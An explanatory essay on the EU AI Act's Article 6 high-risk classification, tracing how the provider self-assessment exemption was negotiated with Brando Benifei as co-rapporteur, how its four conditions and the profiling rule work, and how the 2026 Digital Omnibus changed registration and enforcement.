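# Brando Benifei and the dispute over which AI systems count as high-risk under Article 6 of the EU AI Act

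## High-risk AI in the EU AI Act and Benifei's part in writing it

The EU AI Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI and puts strict duties on others, which it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the law lists sensitive uses that belong in the high-risk class, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider is the company or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

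The dispute is over who should decide whether a listed system is exempt from high-risk classification. The legislators who drew up the list could have decided for every listed system at once, or a public authority could assess each system before it goes on sale. Under the current Act, the provider decides and the authorities may check afterwards. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, was one of the two members of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the Act, so the exemption is partly his work. It is hard to establish how large his part was because of the way the EU makes its laws.

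### Risk levels and the two routes into the high-risk class

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted the law around the idea that the rules should get stricter as the risk goes up. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview has four levels. For a firm that sells software to personnel departments, they work out roughly like this:

| Level of risk | What the Act does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
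| Unacceptable | Bans the practice | Software that reads employees' emotions at work |
| High | Allows the system, subject to strict duties | Software that sorts CVs for recruiters |
| Limited | Requires openness towards users | A chatbot for applicants, which must tell them it is a machine |
| Minimal or none | Imposes no specific duties | A spam filter on the recruiters' mailbox |

Eight of the Act's nine bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The dispute over Article 6 is about the boundary between high-risk systems, in the second row, and the systems below them, which have much lower compliance costs.

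An AI system can be classed as high-risk by two routes. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a toy or medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The exemption does not apply to this route.

Article 6(2) adds the uses listed in Annex III to the high-risk category. These usually involve no physical product and have no existing inspector. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to its 2021 proposal describes them as "stand-alone" systems that mainly affect fundamental rights. The harm is that somebody doesn't get a job or a loan. This is much harder to measure than an injury, which is probably one reason people disagree about when the harm becomes significant.

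Suppose a company sells a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants for an employer. The program falls under Article 6(2) because recruitment is on the Annex III list. Article 6(1) doesn't apply, since the program isn't part of a toy or a medical device. According to *Recital 57*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such systems are classed as high-risk because they can appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers. The same reasoning applies to software used to decide promotions and dismissals, monitor staff, or assign tasks based on a person's behaviour or personality.

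Whether a system is on the high-risk list depends on the purpose for which the provider sells it. The same ranking engine would not be on the list if it were sold to a shop for sorting customer emails.

### What a provider in the high-risk class must do

Once its program is high-risk, the company must run a risk-management process and show that the data behind the program meet quality criteria. For a CV sorter, that would include examining any past hiring decisions it learned from. The company must also write technical documentation detailed enough for an authority to judge compliance. Small firms may use a simplified form, an option that the 2026 amendments extended to somewhat larger companies. The program must be accurate, robust and secure, keep records of its operation, come with information the employer can use, and allow a person to oversee it. The company also needs a quality-management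 system, and after the sale it must monitor the product and report serious incidents.

Before the sale, the system undergoes a conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets all these requirements. Providers of nearly all Annex III systems carry out this check themselves, without an outside auditor. The European Commission proposed this approach in 2021, arguing that the sector was moving fast and that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to build up. It made an exception for remote biometric identification, meaning systems that recognise people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features. That division has largely survived. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists the system types for which outside assessors can seek accreditation, and the only Annex III entries are biometric.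 After the check, the provider enters the system in an EU database.

So the company with the CV sorter assesses its own program whether or not the program is classed as high-risk. If it is, the company checks it against a long set of legal requirements. To take the exemption, the company first judges whether the program poses a significant risk at all. If it decides the program doesn't, most of the other requirements no longer apply, so a lot depends on that one judgement.

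Some of the requirements are also still rather abstract. Technical standards are meant to specify them, and a provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. *AI Act* (2025), from Parliament's research service (EPRS), reports that the European standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then a second one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

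### The Commission's 2021 rule

The law that the Commission proposed in April 2021 did not include this self-sorting. Its one-sentence Article 6(2) provided that "AI systems referred to in Annex III shall also be considered high-risk". Any system whose use was listed in that annex counted as high-risk, however much or little risk the particular product posed.

Such a rule is attractive because everyone can apply it and get the same answer. A provider, a competitor and a rejected applicant could each read the list and know whether the CV sorter was high-risk. The European Commission defended the rule's breadth by arguing that the list covered only a limited number of systems whose risks had already materialised or soon would. The proposal also let the Commission add uses by delegated act (a secondary rule that the Commission adopts under powers in the main law), provided they fell within the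 eight areas already in Annex III and carried at least as much risk as the uses already there. Article 7 of the proposal did not let the Commission remove uses.

But the rule was crude. A second program might only convert applicants' CVs into a uniform layout so that a recruiter can read them more easily. Because its makers sell it for recruitment, it would arguably have been in the same class as a program that rejects people, with the same duties. The Commission had promised to impose burdens only where a system was likely to pose high risks, and it is hard to see how burdening the layout program fits that promise.

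Because no system was exempt once its use was on the list, anyone who thought the law too broad or too narrow had to argue over which uses were listed. That argument began almost at once. In a 2021 redraft, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, added AI for insurance, digital infrastructure and controlling emissions and pollution, and removed crime analytics by the police. In Parliament the pressure was for a wider class, and the committees' text of May 2023 extended the high-risk classification to health, security and the environment, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*.

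The enacted law, in the version on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, keeps the 2021 sentence almost word for word. The change is in the next two paragraphs. Paragraph 3 contains the exemption, which covers systems that meet any one of four conditions and do not profile people. Paragraph 4 lets a provider "who considers" that its system is not high-risk make that decision without prior approval. The provider must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system, and give the assessment to national authorities on request.

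### What a co-rapporteur can and cannot decide

The exemption came out of negotiations between Parliament and the Council, in which Benifei played a leading but limited role.

For most EU laws, the Commission proposes a text, and Parliament and the Council must then agree on an identical version. In Parliament, the committee in charge appoints a rapporteur. According to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, the political group that gets the file chooses the rapporteur, who drafts the committee's report, speaks for Parliament on the file and guides the file through the negotiations. Each of the other groups appoints a shadow rapporteur to coordinate its amendments and represent it in the negotiations.

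The AI Act went to two committees jointly, so it had two rapporteurs. Benifei, a Socialist, came from the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian in the liberal Renew Europe group, came from the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs. They shared one report, so both had to agree to its wording.

The real bargaining takes place in trilogues, closed meetings of Parliament, the Council and the Commission. They are the normal way of making EU law, and Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counts 973 of them in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term. Parliament's team works from a mandate and reports back to the committee after each meeting. The committee chair or a vice-chair presides over the team, and the shadow rapporteurs have a right to sit in it. Any deal then needs a vote in committee and another in plenary, the full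 Parliament. Members can still table amendments at that stage, but Del Monte points out that a successful one would send the text back for renegotiation with the Council, so members are under strong pressure to accept the deal whole. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the Council, and the member states must also approve the result.

The two committees adopted the joint report on the AI Act on 11 May 2023, by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, and according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*, the first trilogue started that evening. The European Parliament's minutes, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), record that Tudorache asked the chamber after the vote to send the file back to committee for negotiations. Under this procedure, the amendments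 that the plenary has passed become the negotiating team's mandate, so from then on Benifei and Tudorache were negotiating for a text that the whole Parliament had voted on.

Negotiators reached a political deal in early December 2023. Eunews reported that the committees approved it on 13 February 2024. The plenary approved it on 13 March, with 523 votes in favour, 46 against and 49 abstentions (Kroet, 2024, *Lawmakers approve AI Act with overwhelming majority*). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

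Benifei therefore had a lot of influence over the Act. He could write the first draft with Tudorache and propose compromises to the other groups, and in the trilogues he helped judge what Parliament should keep and what it should concede. He could not set Parliament's position alone or make the Council accept it.

It is also hard for outsiders to tell who gave way on a given point. The working paper of a trilogue is a table with a column for each institution's position and another for the compromise, so it shows where the institutions started and ended up but not who made concessions. In a case that Del Monte cites, EU judges found that trilogues were not transparent enough because they lacked detailed and uniform minutes. A clause in the final Act is therefore good evidence of what Parliament and the Council could both accept, but only weak evidence of what Benifei wanted.

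### Benifei's offices, and a rule that does not yet apply

While working on the Act, Benifei led the European Parliament delegation of the Partito Democratico, the Italian centre-left party in the Socialists and Democrats group, according to the OECD's *Brando Benifei* profile. He was then in his second term. He won a third in 2024 and now chairs Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States.

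Since October 2024 Benifei has co-chaired, for the Internal Market Committee, the working group through which Parliament follows the Act's implementation. His counterpart from the Civil Liberties Committee is Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew. When they took over, Kroet (2024), in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*, expected most of the group's discussions to be closed to the public. The group meets monthly and talks to the Commission, regulators, companies and civil society. The Commission and the national authorities enforce the Act.

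Member states have been slow to name those national authorities. *Échange interparlementaire* (Keuten, 2026), a report to the Belgian parliament on a meeting in April 2026, records Benifei's warning that by March only eight member states had named the market surveillance authority that serves as their central contact point. They had been required to do so since August 2025. The delay matters for self-assessment because a national authority is the body that can ask a provider to show why it thought its system exempt.

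The duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In the Digital Omnibus on AI, of 8 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for regulated products to 2 August 2028, citing delays in standards and national supervision. The classification rules in Article 6 apply from the same dates, so no provider has yet had to defend its use of the exemption under rules in force.

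A CV sorter already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly on or after that date, so some CV sorters may never have to comply. But providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

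## How the exemption was negotiated, 2022 to 2023

### The co-rapporteurs' first draft

Benifei and Tudorache's first text on the AI Act had no exemption. Their joint draft report, dated 20 April 2022, contained more than 300 amendments to the Commission's proposal (European Parliament, 2022). Amendment 77 is to Article 5, on banned practices, and the next, amendment 78, is to Article 7, on how the Commission may update the high-risk list. They proposed no change to Article 6, so their draft would have kept the rule that every listed system is high-risk.

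The two rapporteurs wanted a longer list of high-risk uses. They added AI that helps decide who is eligible for health or life insurance, AI that ranks emergency patients by urgency, AI that affects children's development, and AI that parties use to influence voters. They also added deepfakes of real people and machine-written articles that pass for human work, and deleted the Commission's exception for small firms that ran a credit-scoring system for their own use. They took two police uses off the list, but only because they wanted to ban predictive policing outright.

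They wrote in their explanatory statement that no AI system should be excluded in advance "by carving out exceptions for particular types of AI systems". That passage is about the scope of the whole Act, and its example is general-purpose AI, so it does not show that they opposed exempting a particular CV program because it poses little risk. They also wrote that the draft contained the points on which they "could easily agree". So they may have been silent on Article 6 because both men liked the automatic rule, or because they had not settled the question and left it for later.

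Civil society groups did not expect an exemption either. *A Milestone in the AI Act negotiations*, a first reaction from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, makes several complaints about the draft, including on biometric surveillance, the environment and gaps in the EU database, but none about providers escaping the high-risk class.

Some members wanted a narrower law. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’* describes the committee debate of 11 May 2022, in which Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), asked colleagues to concentrate on autonomous systems. Tudorache said he and Benifei disagreed with arguments, mainly from the Council, for excluding certain types of AI. Benifei announced that he would ask for an impact assessment to take better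 account of vulnerable people, one of the few points in these early papers attributed to him alone.

### Where the significant-risk test came from

The idea of testing each listed system for its actual risk had been proposed by June 2022, when members filed their own amendments. Parltrack, a site that collects data on Parliament's work, lists those of Svenja Hahn, a German member of Tudorache's Renew group. Under her version of Article 6(2), a system in an Annex III area would be high-risk only if an individual assessment showed that "a significant harm is likely to arise".

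Under a new Article 6a, the provider would carry out that assessment. It would identify the possible harms, estimate their likelihood and severity, and set out the system's benefits. It would also describe its measures against the more likely harms, judge whether a bad outcome could be reversed, and consider how far the system made decisions without a human. If significant harm was likely, the provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but only in proportion to the risks it had found. If not, Hahn's article imposed no further duties, so a company that judged its CV-sorting system unlikely to cause significant harm would not have had to tell anyone.

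This is recognisably the core of the later exemption, since the company judges its own product and the threshold is significant harm. Hahn tabled the amendment but did not necessarily come up with the idea. Parltrack's *Activities of Eva Maydell related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists amendments by Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the EPP, many of which would have lightened the duties of high-risk providers. One would have required human oversight only "where proportionate to the risks" and where technical safeguards were not enough. Hahn's amendment to the same paragraph opens with the same words. The two members belonged to different political groups, so the identical wording is probably not a coincidence. They may have coordinated, or both may have used somebody else's draft.

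The Council had used similar language half a year before Parliament voted on its own text. Under the position that the member states adopted on 6 December 2022, a listed system was high-risk unless its output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to lead to "a significant risk".

Over that winter and spring, the rapporteurs worked the members' amendments into compromise texts that several groups could support. The European Parliament's *Draft Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023), of 9 May, has both rapporteurs' names on the cover, which is normal for such texts and does not mean that they wrote or liked every clause. Rocking Robots, a technology news site, described the new test as an "extra layer" that members had put on top of the Annex III list. By the plenary vote in June 2023, Benifei and Tudorache were jointly responsible for a text with a test that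 their own draft had lacked. Benifei had accepted the test, but the drafts do not show whether he did so from conviction or to hold a majority together.

### Three versions of Article 6

The trilogues therefore began with three different rules. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 25 September from the Spanish presidency, sets the institutions' texts side by side. On listed systems, they come down to this:

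| Text | When a listed system is high-risk | If the provider thinks its system is exempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission, April 2021 | Always | No exemption is available |
| Council, December 2022 | Unless its output is "purely accessory" to a decision and so unlikely to lead to a significant risk | Article 6 requires no notice to an authority |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Only if it poses a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | The provider notifies an authority, which has three months to object |

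Under the Council's version, the exemption depended on how much the system's output mattered to the decision. Its recital listed translation for information and document management as examples of accessory work. The program that only puts CVs into a uniform layout would probably have qualified, but the one that ranks applicants would not, because the recital added that profiling should not typically count as accessory. The Commission would have had a year from the law's entry into force to define "purely accessory" more precisely.

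Parliament's test was wider, since a system could be central to a decision and still fall outside the high-risk class if it posed no significant risk of harm. Parliament also changed the default. The Council's text treated a listed system as high-risk unless it was exempted, while Parliament's treated it as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. For critical infrastructure, a significant risk to the environment counted too.

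Parliament's procedure, however, was much stricter. It required a provider that thought its system harmless to send a "reasoned notification" to the national supervisory authority, or to a planned EU-level AI Office if the provider intended the system for use in two or more countries. A one-page summary could be enough. If the authority thought the provider had misclassified the system, it had three months to object and explain why, and the provider could answer with further arguments.

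The provider could put its CV sorter on sale the day after sending the notice, without waiting for a reply. But if it had misclassified the system and sold it before the authority's three-month deadline, it faced a fine, so a cautious company would have waited. An authority that let the deadline pass could still step in later if the system presented a risk. Each authority also had to report every year how many notices it had received and what it had decided, which would have given the AI Office a rough count of the companies using the exemption.

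This duty to notify was much weaker than a licensing requirement. It might not have worked very well in practice, given how slowly the member states have since named their authorities, but it would have required an official to review every claim to the exemption by a deadline.

### The presidency's compromise of September 2023

The presidency wrote its September note for the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, whose permission it needed to offer Parliament new terms at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October. The presidency proposed a "rule-exception approach", under which listed systems would be high-risk by default, as the Council wanted, and exempt only in exceptional cases where they posed no significant risk of harm.

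Providers would decide for themselves whether their system was exempt, and it had to meet only one of three criteria. The first covered systems that performed a narrow procedural task of low complexity, such as labelling files. The second covered systems that confirmed or improved an accessory factor in a human assessment without replacing that assessment. The third covered systems that did only preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiled people would always be high-risk. This firm rule replaced the phrase "not typically" in the Council's recital.

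The duties to document the assessment and register the system were already close to those in today's Article 6(4). In the database, the provider would name the criterion it relied on and briefly summarize its grounds. Authorities could run random checks and order a provider to correct a wrong classification. They could fine a provider that failed to do so, or that had misclassified its system to get round the rules.

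This draft omits Parliament's notification procedure. The column for the agreed text is blank beside both the three-month review and the fine for selling too early. A database entry replaces the procedure, and it is a weaker check. A notice would have obliged an official to decide within three months whether to object, whereas nobody has to read a database entry. Under the draft, an authority has to evaluate a system only once it has "sufficient reasons" to think the classification is wrong.

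According to the presidency's note, one difference remained. Parliament wanted to change the three criteria to give providers "more flexibility" in classifying their systems, which is at odds with the view of Parliament as the side that wanted tighter rules. The presidency asked the ambassadors whether they could accept the change. Around the same time, more than 115 civil society organisations were urging members of Parliament to restore the Commission's automatic rule, according to BCSDN, a Balkan network of such groups.

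That sentence is the Council's account of what Parliament wanted. The presidency was writing to persuade member governments to make concessions, so it had some reason to make the remaining gap look small. The sentence also refers only to "the EP", so the wish for flexibility could have come from either rapporteur or any of the shadow rapporteurs. The note is fair evidence that Parliament's negotiators, as a team, asked for looser criteria, but not that Benifei personally wanted them, although as co-rapporteur he helped to present the team's position.

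If the presidency was right that only one difference remained, Parliament's team had by then stopped insisting on notification. That was probably its largest concession on Article 6, and the negotiating texts contain no explanation for it.

### The Legal Service's paper and the October deal

In a note of 17 October, the Council of the European Union called the talks on classification at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October "inconclusive". The presidency planned to return to the subject on 24 October with the mandate the ambassadors had given it on 29 September, so the Council's formal position did not change between the two meetings.

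In between, Parliament's own lawyers raised doubts. The press reported that the Legal Service had given a negative opinion on the exemption criteria, known in Brussels as "filters". Schmalenberger (2023), in *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*, asked Parliament for a copy under the EU's rules on access to documents. Parliament replied that the Legal Service had not drawn up a formal opinion. Parliament had found only a Legal Service "non-paper", an informal discussion document that does not commit the institution. The non-paper, dated 13 October 2023, covered Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III, and Parliament then placed it in its public register. The press reports had therefore overstated the document's status, though this does not mean the lawyers' criticism was wrong.

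The details of the criticism are less clear. Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act* mentions "legal concerns" about the exemptions but does not explain them. The non-paper's title shows only that it covered the classification rule, the list of high-risk uses, and the Commission's power to change that list.

According to Digital Watch, the leading members still put out a revised text that largely kept the exemption conditions. Systems that profile people stayed high-risk. Market surveillance authorities could assess a system and fine a provider for misclassifying it, and the Commission could adjust the conditions in certain circumstances. Versions of all these safeguards were already in the presidency's September draft, so if the members meant them as an answer to the lawyers, they were mostly repeating themselves.

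Digital Watch describes these members as responsible for shaping the Act but doesn't name them. The description fits Benifei and Tudorache best, though it could include some of the shadow rapporteurs. The negotiating record has no stronger evidence that Benifei continued to support the filter after a warning, and even here he was acting with others.

The negotiators agreed on the mechanism at the fourth trilogue, on 24 October. The Council of the European Union printed the agreed wording in a note of 24 November, and it is close to what is now law. Article 6(2) returns to the Commission's sentence, and the exemption follows as a derogation for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". That phrase seems to come from the Council's "purely accessory" test.

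The conditions now gave providers more room than in September, which fits the presidency's report of what Parliament had been asking for. There were four conditions instead of three, and a narrow procedural task no longer had to be "of low complexity". The same text required the Commission to publish guidelines with a comprehensive list of practical examples. The Commission could add or modify conditions only on "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems posed no significant risk. The row for Parliament's notification procedure was still blank.

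Two days after the trilogue, the law firm Morgan Lewis asked in *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) how anyone would establish that a system qualified for the exemption and what burden of proof would apply.

The November note gives some idea of Parliament's priorities by then. The twelve topics it lists for the last trilogue, in December, include the fundamental rights impact assessment but not the classification of high-risk systems. Parliament wanted users of high-risk systems to carry out this assessment before using them. The presidency told the ambassadors that some form of it was "absolutely necessary" for a deal with Parliament. Benifei had called for an impact assessment in May 2022. Neither the notes nor the tables of drafts record a trade in which he gave up the notification procedure to save the assessment, though he may have done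 so.

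## The exemption in law: conditions, checks and the 2026 amendments

The wording negotiators agreed in October 2023 became Article 6(3) with few changes, and the 2026 amendments did not alter it. To claim the exemption, a provider must show that its listed system meets at least one of the four conditions and does not profile people.

### The risk test and the four conditions

The general test in Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can meet this test by having no material influence on the outcome of a decision. *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, ai-act-law.eu's copy of part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines this as having no impact on the substance, and therefore the outcome, of a decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. A program that only puts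 every CV into the same font would pass, but it would fail if it also chose which CVs a recruiter opens.

Article 6(3) ties the general test to the four conditions. If the test stood alone, providers could argue about how much harm is significant. The recital even mentions systems that are harmless because they do not damage people's interests "substantially", which is different from having no influence. The European Commission, however, treats the four conditions as the whole test. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), of 19 May, rule out any separate assessment of risk. A provider whose system meets none of the conditions cannot argue that it is harmless in practice, while a system that meets one may be exempt even if some risk remains. The Commission also wants the conditions read narrowly, because they are an exception to rules that protect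 fundamental rights.

This reading makes self-assessment easier to check, because an authority can compare a program with a description of a task more easily than it can measure harm to someone's career. But a harmless system of a kind that nobody foresaw stays high-risk.

The first condition is that the system performs a narrow procedural task. The recital's examples are turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and finding duplicates among a large number of applications. The Commission adds the example of a program that sorts school applications by the grade applied for. The Commission considers that a program no longer qualifies if it scores material or labels it as more or less useful, because that is a value judgement.

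A system can also qualify for the exemption by improving the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a finished document. It may not replace that result. A program could flag a contradiction in an official's finished report on a benefits claim, but it would fail the condition if it returned a substantially different decision.

The third condition covers software that looks for patterns in past decisions or departures from those patterns. In the recital's example, a program checks a teacher's marks afterwards and flags any that don't fit the teacher's usual pattern. This condition gives software a larger role than the others do, because its findings can lead someone to change a decision. The Commission therefore insists that the human assessment be complete before the program runs. The program may not propose a new mark, and a person must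 properly review whatever it flags, including the material behind the original decision.

Finally, a system may carry out a preparatory task, such as indexing files or translating documents before an assessment begins. The Commission considers the role of the task in the decision and how close it comes to the final step. A program that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions is preparatory, because it supplies general information. It would not be preparatory if it recommended an outcome for the claimant.

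According to the European Commission's copy of Article 6, the Commission can add or modify these conditions by delegated act, but it must delete one if solid evidence shows that people would otherwise be less well protected. No change may lower the overall level of protection. The amended law, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives Parliament and the Council at least three months each to block such an act and lets either revoke the Commission's power altogether.

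### Profiling

A system that meets one of the conditions is still high-risk if it profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of somebody, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Processing by an AI system is always automated, so the provider has to check whether the system uses personal data and whether it evaluates the person. Sorting people by age or height is profiling only when the purpose is to judge them or predict what they will do.

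Two of the European Commission's examples concern programs that audit hiring. One searches anonymised records of past decisions for signs of bias and is exempt under the condition on past patterns. The other looks for departures from company policy while recruitment is under way, and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. It is high-risk because it profiles those recruiters, even though the Annex III entry on recruitment is mainly meant to protect applicants.

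### One CV tool, with and without ranking

Suppose a company sells a tool that copies information from CVs into fixed fields for education, past employers and languages, which recruiters can then search. The next version also ranks the candidates for each vacancy.

| Question | Structured fields only | With candidate ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the use on the Annex III list? | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment |
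| Does the tool meet one of the four conditions? | Yes, a narrow procedural or preparatory task | No, it evaluates the candidates |
| Does it profile people? | No, it records facts without judging anyone | Yes, it judges applicants' suitability from their personal data |
| Result | Exempt | High-risk |

The second question determines whether the first version is high-risk. Unless it met one of the four conditions, it would be high-risk like anything else on the list, however little harm it did. Recital 53 names this kind of task, and the Commission lists a nearly identical CV tool as exempt. The Commission calls that tool's work a narrow procedural task but cites the point of Article 6(3) that covers preparatory tasks, probably by mistake. This makes no practical difference, because under the draft a procedural task that comes before the assessment can meet both conditions.

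The version with ranking fails the second and third questions. The Commission mostly relies on the second when it discusses tools like this, pointing to their material influence on who gets an interview. The profiling rule seems the stronger basis because it is an absolute rule in the Act itself, whereas a provider could always argue about what counts as "narrow" or "preparatory".

The company can't exempt the ranking feature by promising that a recruiter will make the final decision, because human involvement counts only as evidence of what the tool's task is. In the Commission's example of a ranking tool, recruiters can override the scores, but the tool is still high-risk because the scores are a primary input to their decision.

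Some cases in between are much harder to classify. The Commission exempts a database of CVs that recruiters can search, but it considers a tool high-risk if the tool takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, searches CV databases and online profiles, and produces a shortlist. Yet a recruiter who types the same criteria into the exempt database also gets back a list of names. The difference may be that the shortlisting tool identifies the matches itself and presents them as candidates, but a provider who wanted the exemption could describe many shortlisting tools as searchable databases.

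### Systems split into parts

In the European Commission's view, a company cannot avoid the problem by selling the CV reader and the ranking engine as two products and claiming the exemption for the reader. The Commission treats AI systems that work together as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and no part of that system is then exempt. It treats AI agents that coordinate their actions towards a high-risk purpose the same way.

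A part of an AI system keeps its exemption only if it is separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. A tool that extracts fields from CVs and sends them straight to the ranking engine would fail. An interview scheduler sold with the same system would probably pass, because the ranking doesn't depend on it.

The outcome is less clear when an employer buys the reader from one company and the ranking engine from another, and connects them itself. The Commission ties classification to the provider's intended purpose, so the maker of the reader would have a good case for keeping its exemption if it had not designed or marketed the reader for use with a ranking engine.

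All of this comes from draft guidelines. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, so even the draft was more than three months late. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended its consultation from 23 June to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted it by early December.

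The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) will not be binding even in their final version, and they state that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. They will still carry weight, because the Act requires national authorities to use them when reviewing a provider's classification.

### What happens after the provider decides

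Article 6(4) requires the provider to write an assessment. The European Commission expects the provider to describe the system's purpose, explain why the use is on the Annex III list, state which condition applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile anyone.

The exemption also frees the provider's customers, such as an employer using an exempt CV tool, from the duties that the Act places on users of high-risk systems. Data protection and employment law still apply. The Commission encourages these customers to check the EU database to see whether the provider has claimed the exemption.

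An authority that doubts the claim follows the procedure in *Article 80*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If it has "sufficient reason" to think that the system is high-risk, it must evaluate the classification. If the evaluation confirms that the system is high-risk, the authority orders the provider to bring it into compliance and can set a deadline. Where the system is in use in other countries, the authority also informs the Commission and the other member states, and the provider must correct every copy it has supplied in the EU.

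The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to get round the high-risk requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time pays no fine under this article, which is fair given how uncertain some of the boundaries are. But this also means that a provider with a borderline system risks little by claiming the exemption first and complying later if an authority objects. To fine it for the original claim, the authority would have to show that it intended to get round the requirements, and the best evidence would often be the provider's own assessment.

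*EU AI Act penalties enforcement*, an online guide, lists three ceilings for fines: €35 million or 7% of turnover, €15 million or 3%, and €7.5 million or 1%. The highest is for banned practices, so misclassification most likely falls under the second. The 2026 amendments lowered the ceiling for small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm, to whichever of the two amounts is lower. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face a fine of at most €3 million under the second ceiling.

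The amendments also made the AI Office, a part of the Commission, solely responsible for checking most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose AI model. The AI Office would therefore oversee a large AI developer's CV tool built on its own model, while the national authority would still oversee a start-up's tool built on that model. In its own cases, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises and act on complaints, which matter because a rejected applicant is more likely than an official to notice that a supposedly procedural tool is sorting people.

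### The registration duty and the Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), to abolish the duty to register exempt systems in the EU database. In the proposal's memorandum, it justified the change as a way to reduce the burden on providers whose systems perform only narrow or procedural tasks. It estimated that the whole package would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million, but that sum also covers simpler documentation for mid-sized companies and many other measures. Abolishing the registration duty probably accounts for only a small part of the savings, since an entry takes a few lines of information that the provider already has.

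The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it regarded the amendments as technical. It also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, reasoning that the package changed neither which systems the Act covers nor its substantive requirements. That reasoning holds for systems that really are exempt, but the register is most useful when a provider has wrongly concluded that its system is exempt. An authority can ask for a written assessment only if it knows the system exists, and without a register it would have to learn of it from a complaint, a news report or its own market research.

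Researchers would also have lost a source of data. The Act permits a provider to exempt its own system, but the legal text doesn't show how many providers will do so or how many will interpret the conditions too loosely. The database is the obvious source for a first count of exemptions. Estimating abuse would also require knowing how often authorities overturn the claims they examine, and those figures cannot exist until the rules apply.

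Parliament and the Council kept the duty. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the joint text of 18 June, and the law took effect on 27 July. In its recitals the European Parliament and Council call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They also wanted a simpler and more proportionate entry, so they shortened the form. Under the amended European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the provider of an exempt system must still enter:

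- its name, address and contact details
- the same details for anyone who submits the entry on its behalf
- the same details for its authorised representative, if it has one
- the system's trade name and any other reference that identifies it
- a description of the system's intended purpose
- the condition or conditions in Article 6(3) on which it relies
- whether the system is on the market or in service, withdrawn or recalled

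Under the amendments, providers no longer have to list the member states where the system is available or briefly summarise the grounds for the exemption. Losing the summary is more serious. The public entry for the CV tool will name the company, describe the tool and give "narrow procedural task" as the condition, but a rejected applicant or a journalist will not learn why the company thinks the condition fits. An authority can still get the reasons by asking for the assessment, but it will have less information when choosing which entries to examine.

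For policing, migration and border control, the entry contains even less information. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, it goes into a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and it omits the condition on which the provider relies. An authority looking for doubtful claims in these areas can judge only by the description of the system's purpose.

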